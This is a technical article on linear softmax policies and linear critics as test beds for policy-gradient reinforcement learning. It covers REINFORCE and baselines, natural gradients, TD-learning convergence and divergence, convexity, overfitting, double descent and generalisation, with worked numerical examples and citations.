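# Linear softmax policies and critics as test beds for policy-gradient methods, and what they show about deep networks

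## Linear softmax policies, linear critics and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards, without being shown the right action. The agent tries actions, receives numbers that score the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the scores. Policy-gradient methods are one family of techniques for making that adjustment. They describe the agent's behaviour as probabilities that depend on adjustable numbers, the parameters, and move the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Engineers use these methods to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and large language models.

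In those applications, a deep neural network with thousands to billions of parameters usually produces the probabilities. Much of the theory, and many of the experiments on why the methods work or fail, concern a far simpler policy that takes weighted sums of a fixed list of features and turns them into probabilities. Researchers often pair it with an equally simple estimate of future reward, and they can analyse such a model with pencil and paper. Their conclusions may not hold for deep networks, because a deep network also learns the features.

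### States, actions, returns and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step t the agent is in a state s_t, picks an action a_t, receives a reward r_t and moves to a new state, which may be random but depends only on the current state and action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) works through CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The state consists of four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), and the two actions push the cart left or right. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every step until the pole tips past 12 degrees, the cart strays too far from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

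The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s, and the action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A bandit is a problem with one state in which each action gives only an immediate reward, so the return is that reward.

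### The policy-gradient theorem and REINFORCE

Let θ be the policy's parameters and J(θ) the value of the starting state under that policy. To increase J by gradient ascent, the agent needs the gradient of J, the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to θ. This gradient is hard to compute directly because changing θ changes both the actions the agent takes and the states it reaches, and the effect on the states depends on the environment's dynamics, which the agent does not know.

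Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), proved that the second effect drops out of the formula:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s. The gradient formula contains no derivative of d. The proof starts by differentiating V(s), which is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's actions. This gives a local term containing ∇π and a second term containing ∇Q. Q depends on θ only through the values of the next states, so the second term is a discounted average of ∇V over those states. Repeatedly substituting the same expression for ∇V leaves a sum of local terms over every state the agent can reach, each weighted by the discounted probability of being in that state at a given time step. Summed over time steps, the weights for state s equal d(s).

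The formula still contains Q, which the agent does not know, and a sum over all actions, of which it tries only one at a time. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, deals with both. Since ∇π equals π times ∇log π, the inner sum is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself, and the agent can estimate it by acting. It can also use the return it observes in place of Q. One episode then yields the estimate

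ĝ = Σ_t γ^t G_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

The vector ∇log π(a|s), called the score, points in the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. REINFORCE moves the policy parameters along the score of each action the agent took, in proportion to the return that followed. The resulting gradient estimate equals ∇J on average, but a single estimate can be far off because the return depends on chance in every later action and transition. Gradient variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its expected value. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 1999 that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with a value function, and had received little attention for that reason.

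The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s) from the return, a quantity that may depend on the state but not on the sampled action. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, because the probabilities in a state always sum to 1:

Σ_a ∇π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) ∇(Σ_a π(a|s)) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

Sutton and colleagues noted that subtracting a baseline affects none of their theorems but can substantially change the variance of the gradient estimate. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names the state value V(s) as the common choice of baseline because it is correlated with Q(s,a) and similar in size. Subtracting it therefore leaves a small number, an estimate of the advantage, which produces a small update.

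### The linear softmax policy and its score

Nothing so far depends on the form of the policy. A linear softmax policy, also called a log-linear policy, describes each pair of state and action by a fixed feature vector φ(s,a), scores the pair with the weighted sum θ·φ(s,a), and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(θ·φ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(θ·φ(s,b))

For any θ, the exponentials keep every probability positive and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. Sutton and colleagues used this policy as their worked example and called it a Gibbs distribution.

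Its score has a simple closed form, which Santana derives step by step. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = θ·φ(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(θ·φ(s,b))

The gradient of the first term is φ(s,a). By the chain rule, the gradient of the second is the sum of the vectors φ(s,b), each multiplied by exp(θ·φ(s,b)) and divided by the total of the exponentials. That ratio is just π(b|s). So

∇log π(a|s) = φ(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) φ(s,b)

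The score is the feature vector of the chosen action minus the policy's average feature vector in that state. It averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy, and its length is at most the greatest distance between two feature vectors in that state. The score is close to zero for an action that the policy takes almost every time, because the average is then almost equal to that action's feature vector.

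The same formula holds for a neural softmax policy if φ(s,a) is replaced by the gradient of the network's output for that action with respect to all of its weights. This gradient changes during training, whereas φ(s,a) stays fixed, and most doubts about carrying results between linear and neural policies stem from that difference.

Many implementations give each action its own weight vector and use features of the state alone. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) sets up its linear experiments this way, and so does Santana for CartPole, with four weights for the left push and four for the right. This is equivalent to using a single weight vector with features φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) has the state's features in the block for action a and zeros elsewhere. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two weight vectors, so four of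 Santana's eight weights are redundant.

### One-hot features and tile coding

The features determine what an agent learns about one state from its experience in another. At one extreme, φ(s,a) has an entry for every state-action pair, with a 1 in the entry for (s,a) and 0 elsewhere. With these one-hot features, θ·φ(s,a) is a single parameter, and the linear softmax policy becomes tabular, with a separate parameter for each state-action pair. The score is then 1 − π(a|s) in the entry for the chosen action, −π(b|s) in the entry for every other action b in that state, and 0 in the entries for all other states. A tabular policy can represent any set of action probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but nothing it learns in one state transfers to other states.

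Tile coding is a common way to get some transfer between states when they are points in a continuous space. The designer lays a grid over the space and assigns each cell a feature that equals 1 if the state falls in that cell and 0 otherwise. With a single grid, states in the same cell would have identical features and states in different cells would share none, so the designer uses several grids, called tilings, each shifted by a fraction of a cell. A two-dimensional state under eight tilings of eight by eight cells has 512 features, of which exactly eight equal 1. An update at one state carries over to another in proportion to the number of active cells they share, which is most of them for nearby states and none for distant ones. Wide cells spread learning over a large region, while adding tilings lets the model eventually make finer distinctions.

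### The linear critic

A critic is a learned estimate of value. The linear critic is a weighted sum of state features, V(s) = w·x(s), where x(s) may come from tile coding or any other fixed recipe. The agent trains it by nudging the weights towards a target:

w ← w + β (target − w·x(s)) x(s)

with β a small step size. The target can be the observed return G_t. It can also be r_t + γ w·x(s_{t+1}), one real reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, a practice known as bootstrapping.

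The effect of an inaccurate critic depends on how the agent uses it. Santana warns that a linear value estimate may be too crude for a hard problem and may misguide the policy. If the critic serves only as a baseline, its errors affect the variance of individual updates but not the expected gradient. If the agent also uses the critic to estimate later rewards, which is called bootstrapping, the errors bias the expected gradient. Bootstrapping is still popular because it removes much of the variance of a full return.

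Linear softmax policies have one special partner among critics. Sutton and colleagues showed that an estimate of action values can replace the true Q in the theorem with no error in the gradient at all, provided that it is linear in the policy's score and that the agent has fitted it by least squares. The reason is geometric: a least-squares fit leaves an error that is orthogonal to the score, and the policy gradient only registers what lies along the score. For the linear softmax policy this "compatible" critic is

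f(s,a) = w·(φ(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) φ(s,b))

so it uses the policy's own features, shifted to average zero in each state. It estimates advantages, since an average of zero leaves no room for the overall value of the state.

### A two-action example

An example is a bandit with two actions. The first has reward 1 and feature 1, and the second has reward 0 and feature 0. The single parameter, θ, starts at 0.

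Both weighted sums are 0, so each action has probability 0.5 and the average feature is 0.5. The score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first action and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the second. REINFORCE multiplies the score by the reward, so its estimate is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 if the agent tries the first action and 0 × (−0.5) = 0 if it tries the second. The mean estimate is 0.25, which matches the true gradient. The expected reward is the probability of the first action, 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and its slope at θ = 0 is 0.25. (This curve bends upward for negative θ, so expected return is not concave even in a problem this small.) Each estimate lies 0.25 from the mean, so the variance is 0.25² = 0.0625 and the typical error of a single sample is as large as the gradient itself.

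Subtracting a baseline of 0.5, the value of the current policy, gives (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first action and (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for the second. Both samples equal the true gradient, so the variance is zero.

| | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after the first action | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Estimate after the second action | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.0625 | 0 |
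| Probability of the first action after one update, step size 1 | 0.62 or 0.50 | 0.56 |

Without the baseline, the agent learns nothing from half its trials. With it, the agent learns as much from a bad result as from a good one, because lowering the probability of the second action raises that of the first. The value baseline performs perfectly here partly by luck, since it equals the minimum-variance baseline here only because the two actions are equally likely.

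### The natural policy gradient and the linear-quadratic regulator

An ordinary gradient step measures distance in parameters. This measure is arbitrary, because doubling every feature changes the step but not the set of available policies. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) introduced the natural policy gradient, which measures distance by how much the action probabilities change. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which is the average of the score times its own transpose. In the two-action bandit, if p is the probability of the better action, the ordinary gradient and the Fisher matrix both equal p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is 1 at every p. At p = 0.01 the ordinary gradient is only about 0.01, so an agent that starts there would learn slowly. Kakade showed that the natural gradient moves the policy toward the greedy best action, the one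 that the compatible critic ranks highest, whereas the ordinary gradient moves it only toward a better action. For a linear softmax policy, the natural gradient equals the weight vector w of the fitted compatible critic.

The linear-quadratic regulator is the corresponding simple case for continuous actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, usually with added noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. The controller sets the action to a matrix times the state. In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) call this the most basic problem in continuous control and prove that policy-gradient methods reach the best controller even though the optimisation problem is not convex.

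### The logic of a controlled test bed

Suppose an engineer replaces the critic in a deep agent and the agent scores higher. The new critic may have lowered the variance of the gradient. It may also have changed the gradient's bias, the typical length of an update, and the features in any layers that the policy and critic share. Any of these changes may in turn have affected which states the agent visited. The engineer cannot separate these causes using the final score alone. In a controlled test bed, an experimenter can change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and compute exactly what could only be estimated in a large system.

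*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether baselines affect learning other than by reducing gradient noise. In optimisation theory, the speed of learning depends on the curvature of the objective and the noise in the gradient, and most earlier work had treated baselines purely as a way to reduce that noise. The test requires two baselines that produce the same variance. Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so any two baselines equally far above and below the value that minimises it will do. In the example above, 0 and 1 are such a pair. With baseline 0, the estimate is 0.5 after the good action and 0 after the bad one; with baseline 1, it is 0 after the good action and 0.5 after the bad one. The mean and variance are identical, so neither can explain a difference in how the two agents learn. In the paper's experiments, the agents did learn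 differently. Nobody could set up this comparison with confidence in a large network, because measurements of the variance would themselves be noisy.

Several quantities become exact when the problem has a modest number of states and the features are fixed:

| Quantity | In a small finite problem with fixed features | In a large deep system |
|---|---|---|
| True value of every state | Solve one linear equation per state | Average many sampled returns |
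| True policy gradient | Sum the policy-gradient theorem over all states and actions | Average a very large batch of estimates |
| Gradient variance | Sum over outcomes, or derive a formula | Estimate it from repeated batches |
| Fisher matrix | Sum over states and actions, then invert | Approximate it |
| Smallest error that the critic's features allow | Fit the true values by least squares | No fixed answer, since the features move |

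Sometimes the result can be derived by hand. For a two-armed bandit with rewards 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues wrote the variance of the sampled natural gradient as (1 − p − b)² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the better arm and b is the baseline. This variance grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty, unless b tracks 1 − p. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) contains a similar calculation for continuous control. In the case it studies, the value function of the optimal controller is the squared length of the state plus a constant for each remaining step, and the variance with that function as baseline follows by algebra.

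The first three rows of the table depend on the environment being small, so they would also hold for a small neural policy in the same environment. With a linear policy on CartPole, where the state is continuous, the experimenter still has to estimate values by sampling. Fixed features add an explicit formula for the score, a Fisher matrix of manageable size, and a critic whose lowest possible error is fixed for a given policy.

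The other advantage is that experiments can be repeated many times with little compute. Chung and colleagues ran their two-armed bandit 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, a total of 60,000 updates, which a laptop can easily handle. This many runs helps reveal rare failures. At the smallest step size, 5% of the runs settled on the worse arm, and an experimenter who did only five runs would have had a 77% chance of missing this.

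A fair comparison also tunes each method's step size separately, because one method can beat another at a given step size merely because that step size suits it. *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent* (2024) does this by grid search for two algorithms, using log-linear policies on tile-coded features. Both algorithms solve a small optimisation problem, the inner problem, for every policy update. The paper also varies the number of features and the number of steps spent on the inner problem. In one environment, with few features, one algorithm learned faster than the other, but the gap narrowed when the inner problem got 50 steps instead of 25, so at least part of the gap came from not solving the inner problem fully.

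Santana's linear CartPole policy has 8 weights. A neural policy for the same task with two hidden layers of 64 units, a common choice, has 4,610 parameters: 320 in the first hidden layer, 4,160 in the second and 130 at the output. A value network of the same shape adds another 4,545. The Fisher matrix has 64 entries for the linear policy and about 21 million for the neural one. A linear policy can also be large. Eight tilings with eight intervals along each of CartPole's four state variables would produce 32,768 features and, with two actions, 65,536 weights, about 14 times as many as the neural policy has.

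Santana used REINFORCE to train a linear policy with eight weights on CartPole. In all 30 training runs, the trained policy earned the maximum reward of 500 when it always took its most probable action. He still considers linear policies mainly educational, because they cannot express a non-linear dependence on their features. With two actions and the raw state as input, the policy can only divide the state space with a single flat boundary, with left more probable on one side and right on the other.

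## The overfitting and convexity arguments for linear models

Researchers have two reasons besides ease of calculation to experiment on linear models. The first is convexity. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Every local minimum of such a loss is also a global minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest value from any starting point. If training is convex, a bad result cannot come from unlucky initial weights, so the experimenter can attribute it to the factor under study, such as a noisy gradient. The second reason is overfitting. A model with few parameters cannot memorise the chance details of its training data, so a difference in score between two methods should reflect how well they learn rather than how well their results generalise.

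Both arguments come from supervised learning, in which a model fits a fixed set of examples with known answers. A policy-gradient agent instead generates its own data, and its critic may learn from targets that depend on its own predictions.

### Where training a linear model is convex

Suppose the agent keeps its policy fixed, visits n states with feature vectors x_i and observes the returns G_i. The linear critic can then minimise

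L(w) = (1/n) Σ_i (G_i − w·x_i)²

The second derivative of L in any direction v is (2/n) Σ_i (v·x_i)², which is never negative, so L is convex. Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution in one step:

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀG

where X is the matrix with the vectors x_i as rows. The inverse exists only if the sample contains at least as many independent feature vectors as there are features. Otherwise infinitely many weight vectors fit equally well. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that gradient descent from w = 0 then converges to the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector.

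Fitting a linear softmax policy is also a convex problem if the actions are fixed in advance, as when the policy learns to imitate an expert's recorded choices. The log-probability of a recorded action is θ·φ(s,a) minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The first term is linear in θ. The second is convex, because its matrix of second derivatives is the covariance matrix of the feature vectors under the policy. The log-probability is therefore concave, and maximising it is equivalent to minimising a convex function. Multiplying each log-probability by a fixed non-negative weight, such as an observed return, preserves concavity.

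This nearly describes REINFORCE, whose gradient on a batch of episodes is the gradient of such a weighted log-likelihood. But the agent draws a new batch after each update, so it climbs a different concave function each time, and each function matches expected return only in its slope at the current θ. In the two-action bandit with rewards 1 and 0, a large batch collected at θ = 0 gives the function ½ log p(θ), where p is the probability of the better action. Its slope at θ = 0 is 0.25, which is the true gradient. At θ = −5, its slope is about 0.50, while the slope of expected reward is 0.007. A baseline makes some of the weights negative, so even the function for a single batch is no longer concave.

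### Expected return is not concave

In that bandit, expected reward is the S-shaped curve p(θ), whose second derivative, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), is positive whenever θ is negative. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so exact gradient ascent with step size 1 needs about 160 steps to get from θ = −5 to 0, and about 22,000 steps from θ = −10. Non-concavity slows gradient ascent in this problem but does not lead it to the wrong answer, because the curve rises everywhere and has no local maximum.

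Gradient ascent on a linear softmax policy can converge to a suboptimal action when several actions share features. In *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) constructed a bandit whose four actions have rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6 and feature vectors (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (2, 0). At θ = (3, 3), the policy takes the worst action about 95% of the time. From there, exact gradient ascent converges to the action with reward 8 instead of the one with reward 9.

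The reason is the geometry of the features. The best action can have the highest score only where the second component of θ is negative, and the action with reward 8 only where it is positive. Where it is zero, both actions score 0, and one of the two worse actions scores higher unless θ is exactly zero. To reach the best action, a policy that favours the action with reward 8 would first have to favour an action with reward 7 or 6, or pass through θ = 0, where the average reward is 7.5. Either would lower the expected reward, which gradient ascent with small steps never does. When Lin and colleagues swapped the feature vectors of the actions with rewards 8 and 7, gradient ascent reached the best action from every starting point, so the outcome depends on how the features order the actions.

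Delays can also be much longer than in the two-action case. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a linear softmax policy can stall for an arbitrarily long time near an output with mediocre reward, even with exact gradients. They call the optimisation properties of these objectives "not well understood".

Nonlinear policies can also have convergence guarantees. In *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026) analysed a neural policy with one hidden layer on the linear-quadratic regulator with a one-dimensional state. They found conditions on the step sizes and initial weights under which training converges to the best controller with high probability. Their bounds on convergence speed do not depend on the network's width.

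### Temporal-difference learning is not gradient descent

The convex regression above uses observed returns as targets. Many critics bootstrap instead, and the resulting method is temporal-difference learning, or TD. Write x and x′ for the features of the current and next state. The TD update is

w ← w + β δ x, with δ = r + γ w·x′ − w·x

Gradient descent on ½δ² would move w along δ(x − γx′), since both predictions depend on w. TD leaves out the γx′ term, treating the target as a constant even though it changes with every update. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, showed that the average update is a steepest-descent step on the squared distance to the current target, and noted that this error function changes from one step to the next.

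In general, the average TD update is not gradient descent on any fixed loss. The update has the form b − Aw, where b is the mean of r x and A is the mean of x(x − γx′)ᵀ. If it were the downhill direction of some loss, A would be that loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is always symmetric. But A need not be symmetric. If the agent visits three states in a loop and the features are one-hot, the entry of A in row 1, column 2 is −γ/3, because state 2 follows state 1, while the entry in row 2, column 1 is 0.

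Tsitsiklis and Van Roy nevertheless proved that TD with a linear critic converges with probability 1 if the policy is fixed, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the data are on-policy, meaning that each state appears in training as often as the policy visits it. They measured the distance between two value functions by weighting each state by that frequency. Replacing each function's estimates with the expected reward plus γ times the estimate at the next state multiplies this distance by at most γ. Replacing each result with the nearest function that the linear critic can represent never increases the distance. The two operations together therefore have one fixed point, and TD drifts towards it.

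That fixed point is not the best fit to the true values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bounded its error at 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, and a footnote to their theorem improves the factor to 1/√(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 the two factors are 100 and about 7.

The on-policy condition matters because without it the weight can grow without bound. Suppose state A has the single feature 1 and leads to state B, which has feature 2, with no rewards anywhere, so the correct weight is 0. If the agent trains only on the transition from A, with γ = 0.9, then δ = 1.8w − w = 0.8w, and every update multiplies w by 1 + 0.8β. With β = 0.1, the weight grows about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. If B leads back to A and the agent trains on both transitions, the update at B is proportional to (0.9w − 2w) × 2 = −2.2w, which outweighs the growth at A, and w shrinks to 0.

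Leemon Baird published the best-known example of this kind in 1995. It has seven states, eight weights and no rewards, so weights of zero give every value exactly. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state and stays there, but the training procedure updates all seven equally often, and the weights grow without limit. Learning about one policy from data with a different distribution of states is called off-policy learning. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, notes that researchers often use Baird's example to compare off-policy algorithms. The later gradient-TD algorithms converge on the example, but very slowly.

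Convexity is still available for a bootstrapped linear critic if the experimenter chooses the loss deliberately. Du, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Variance Reduction Methods for Policy Evaluation*, minimised the projected Bellman error, which measures how far the critic's predictions are from their own bootstrapped targets after projecting those targets onto the functions the critic can represent. With A and b as above and C the mean of xxᵀ, this error is

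½ (Aw − b)ᵀ C⁻¹ (Aw − b)

The mean-squared projected Bellman error of a linear critic is a quadratic function of its weights w, with a closed-form minimum that least-squares temporal difference (LSTD) computes directly. LSTD's computation time grows as nd² + d³ for n transitions and d features. The gradient-TD algorithm GTD2 works on an equivalent problem that is convex in w and concave in an auxiliary vector.

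None of these guarantees extends automatically to non-linear critics. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave an example with three states, no rewards and on-policy data, in which TD diverges. The critic has one parameter, and as it increases, the vector of the three predicted values traces an outward spiral. The bootstrapped target is a rotated and slightly smaller copy of the current vector. Because of the rotation, the point on the spiral nearest the target lies further out than the current one, so each update moves the critic away from the correct values, which are all zero. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could diverge in this way.

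The policy must also stay fixed. In the two-action bandit, the policy's value is p, so the value the critic should predict rises with p as the agent improves, for example from 0.5 to 0.9. A linear critic that fits returns solves a convex problem at each moment, but that problem changes as the policy learns, and returns from older policies pull the estimate towards outdated values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy excluded changing policies from their analysis and noted that convergence is recovered if the policy eventually settles.

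### Fitting noise in the returns

The overfitting argument is at its strongest for a critic that fits returns by least squares. Suppose each return equals w*·x_i plus independent noise with variance σ². The fitted values are the projection of the observed returns onto the d-dimensional space of vectors that the critic can produce. The true part of the returns already lies in that space, so the only error is the projected noise. Noise has expected squared length σ² in each of the d dimensions, which makes σ²d in total, or

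average squared error = σ² d/n

per training state. If returns have a standard deviation of 50 and the agent has 1,000 of them, a critic with 5 features has an average squared error of 12.5, so its predictions are typically off by 3.5. With 500 features the error is 1,250 and the predictions are typically off by 35. The larger critic will look better in training, because it has absorbed half the noise: its average squared difference from the observed returns is 1,250, against 2,488 for the smaller one.

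Real returns are less informative than this calculation implies. Two CartPole episodes of 500 steps each give 1,000 state-return pairs, but returns within an episode share most of their rewards and therefore most of their noise, so the effective n is closer to the number of episodes than to the number of steps.

A small critic has low variance, but it is biased if its features cannot represent the true values. Suppose the best fit with 5 features has an average squared error of 400, and the best fit with 500 features has an error of 10. With 1,000 independent returns, the total errors are roughly 412 and 1,260, so the small critic is more accurate. With 100,000 returns, they are about 400 and 22. The two critics have equal error at around 3,200 returns. A researcher who compares linear and neural critics on a small sample may therefore find an advantage for the linear critic that would disappear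 with more data.

The formula is less informative about the policy, because an agent that trains in a simulator usually draws new episodes for each update and so has no fixed set of noisy returns to memorise. Noise adds random movement to its parameters, which is a problem of gradient variance, not overfitting in the usual sense.

### Parameter count and double descent

The d/n formula might suggest that error always grows with the number of parameters. It applies only while d is well below n, and to the states in the training sample. For new states there is an exact result if the features are independent standard normal numbers. The error from noise is σ²d/(n − d − 1) when d is smaller than n − 1. When d exceeds n + 1 and the critic uses the smallest-norm solution, it is σ²n/(d − n − 1). With 1,000 returns:

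| Features | Error from noise, as a multiple of σ² | Expected share of the true weights' squared length in the noise-free fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 100% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 990 | 110 | 100% |
| 1,010 | 111 | 99% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 10% |

With about 1,000 features, the critic can only just fit every noisy return, and doing so often takes very large weights. With 10,000 features, many sets of weights fit the returns, and the one with the smallest norm spreads the noise over many small weights. It also spreads the true signal, which is why the last column falls. Less of the signal is lost when it lies mainly along a few strong features.

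As model size grows, error can therefore fall, rise to a peak and fall again, a pattern called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates the pattern in both a linear model and ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and dates the first reports of it to about three decades before the recent interest. It attributes the second descent to a fall in effective dimensionality, roughly the number of parameter directions that the data determine. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the peak should not appear under common practices such as stopping training early.

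A linear critic can show the same peak. *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) fitted a linear critic by LSTD, with almost no penalty on large weights. The features were the outputs of a hidden layer with fixed random weights. In Taxi-v3, a small navigation task, the training data were 5,000 transitions that covered 310 distinct states. The error over all states peaked at about 310 features, far below the number of transitions. The error on the training transitions showed no peak, so measuring that error alone would have missed it. Penalizing large weights more strongly removed the peak, as did visiting all the states.

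The evidence for double descent in neural agents is weaker. Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five sizes of network on Frozen Lake, a small grid game, with 15 runs each. They interpreted changes in the policy's randomness during training as double descent. But a policy can become less random without generalising better, and they left tests on unseen environments to future work. They also point out that a TD loss can rise while an agent learns successfully, because the agent is reaching new states, so the loss is a poor substitute for testing on unseen environments.

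Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, measured prediction quality directly, though for networks that simulate games rather than for policies. The data were 100,000 recorded steps from each of 26 Atari games. When Kim trained a separate model for each game, larger models did better in some games and worse in others. When one model learned all 26 games, increasing its size improved its predictions for every game once it was large enough to fit the data. Whether a larger model helps can therefore depend on the task and on what else the model learns.

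### Irrelevant observations

An agent can overfit without any noise in its rewards. Song and colleagues found that agents trained on the video game Sonic the Hedgehog relied on the on-screen timer and score, which advance with progress through a level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the target reward in training. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

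They reproduced the problem with a linear policy in the linear-quadratic regulator. The agent observes 100 numbers that encode the state the same way on every level, and 1,000 more that encode it differently on each level. On a single training level, the controller can use either group, or any mixture of the two, at the same cost. Only a controller that ignores the 1,000 changing numbers works on every level, and gradient descent does not find it. If the weights start at zero, every update changes the contributions of the two encodings equally, so the trained controller takes exactly half of its signal from each. On a new level, the half from the changing numbers becomes an unrelated disturbance.

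In the experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly as the square root of the number of changing inputs. Song and colleagues then replaced the single weight matrix with a product of several matrices. The product can represent only the same linear controllers, but it has more parameters and responds differently to gradient descent. Adding matrices or widening them reduced the gap.

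Their tests with neural networks also contradict a simple count of parameters. In one test they showed image-processing networks only the changing part of the observation, so that a network could succeed only by memorising levels:

| Network | Parameters | Memorisation of levels |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | Managed 30, failed at 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | Managed 2, failed at 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | Failed at 2 |

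Song and colleagues trained 16 network architectures on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game, and found that the largest network memorised least. Thirteen of the architectures reached the full training score of 10, but their test scores ranged from 3 to 6.5. Deepening one architecture from 50 layers to 152 left its test score unchanged at 5.5.

### Narrow starting states

A policy can also overfit when it is trained from too few starting states, as Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues reported for simulated robots in 2017. Collecting more episodes from the same starting states reduces noise but may provide no information about starting states missing from training.

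In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) isolated this problem in a version of the linear-quadratic regulator where the cost function doesn't penalize control and the controller can move the state anywhere in one step. The best controller sends every state to zero in one step. With a five-dimensional state, the controller has 25 parameters, and training from a single starting state fixes only 5 of them. Infinitely many controllers therefore have the lowest possible training cost, and they differ in how they handle other starting states.

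Which controller policy gradient finds depends on where the system goes before the controller has learned to stop it. Razin and colleagues compared three systems, with 20 runs of each. In the "identity" system, the state stays where it is unless the controller moves it. During training, the state never leaves the line through its starting point, and the controller learns to do nothing in any other direction. In the "shift" system, the uncontrolled state passes through each coordinate direction in turn, so the first gradient already contains information about all of them. The third system moves the state by a random matrix. Controllers did not handle new starting states at all in the identity system, but did substantially better in the shift and random systems.

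For the shift system, let D be the dimension of the state and H the number of steps in an episode, with H a multiple of D. At the step size that Razin and colleagues analysed, the trained controller leaves a fraction 2(k − 1)/(H + D) of the state uncorrected in direction k, which is zero for the training direction, k = 1. With D = H = 5, the uncorrected fractions in the other four directions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean square is 0.30, compared with 1 for a controller that ignores those directions. The general bound on this mean square is 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)², which is 0.64 here and falls to 0.10 when episodes last 20 steps.

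This result also conflicts with a common view in supervised learning. Gradient descent on an ordinary linear regression from zero weights finds the smallest-norm solution, which people often credit for good generalisation. Here the smallest-norm controller ignores unseen directions, and policy gradient finds a controller with a larger norm that generalises better. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, however, the controllers with smaller norms had smaller generalisation gaps, so neither parameter count nor norm reliably predicts generalisation across problems.

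Razin and colleagues found the same dependence on exploration in neural controllers for a simulated pendulum and a quadcopter. Both systems fall while the controller is untrained, so they visit states below their starting points. The trained networks generalised almost perfectly to lower starting positions. All of these experiments used exact gradients, which leaves open how much sampling noise would change the result.

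Training on more systems is another way to widen coverage. In *Multitask LQG Control*, Toso, Fallah and colleagues (2026) studied a single controller for many related, partially observed linear systems. They proved that the variance of the estimated gradient falls in proportion to the number of training systems. Sharing one controller also introduces a bias that depends on how much the systems differ, so adding training systems does not by itself ensure a good controller for each one.

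### What holds for the critic and the policy

The two arguments apply to different parts of the agent, and some of the claims that people draw from them apply to neither part.

| Claim about linear models | Critic | Softmax policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training is a convex problem | Yes, for returns or projected Bellman error under a fixed policy | Only for fixed actions with non-negative weights, not for expected return |
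| The usual updates reach the best solution | Yes for regression on returns; on-policy TD converges, but to a solution with extra error | Yes with two actions, not always when more actions share features |
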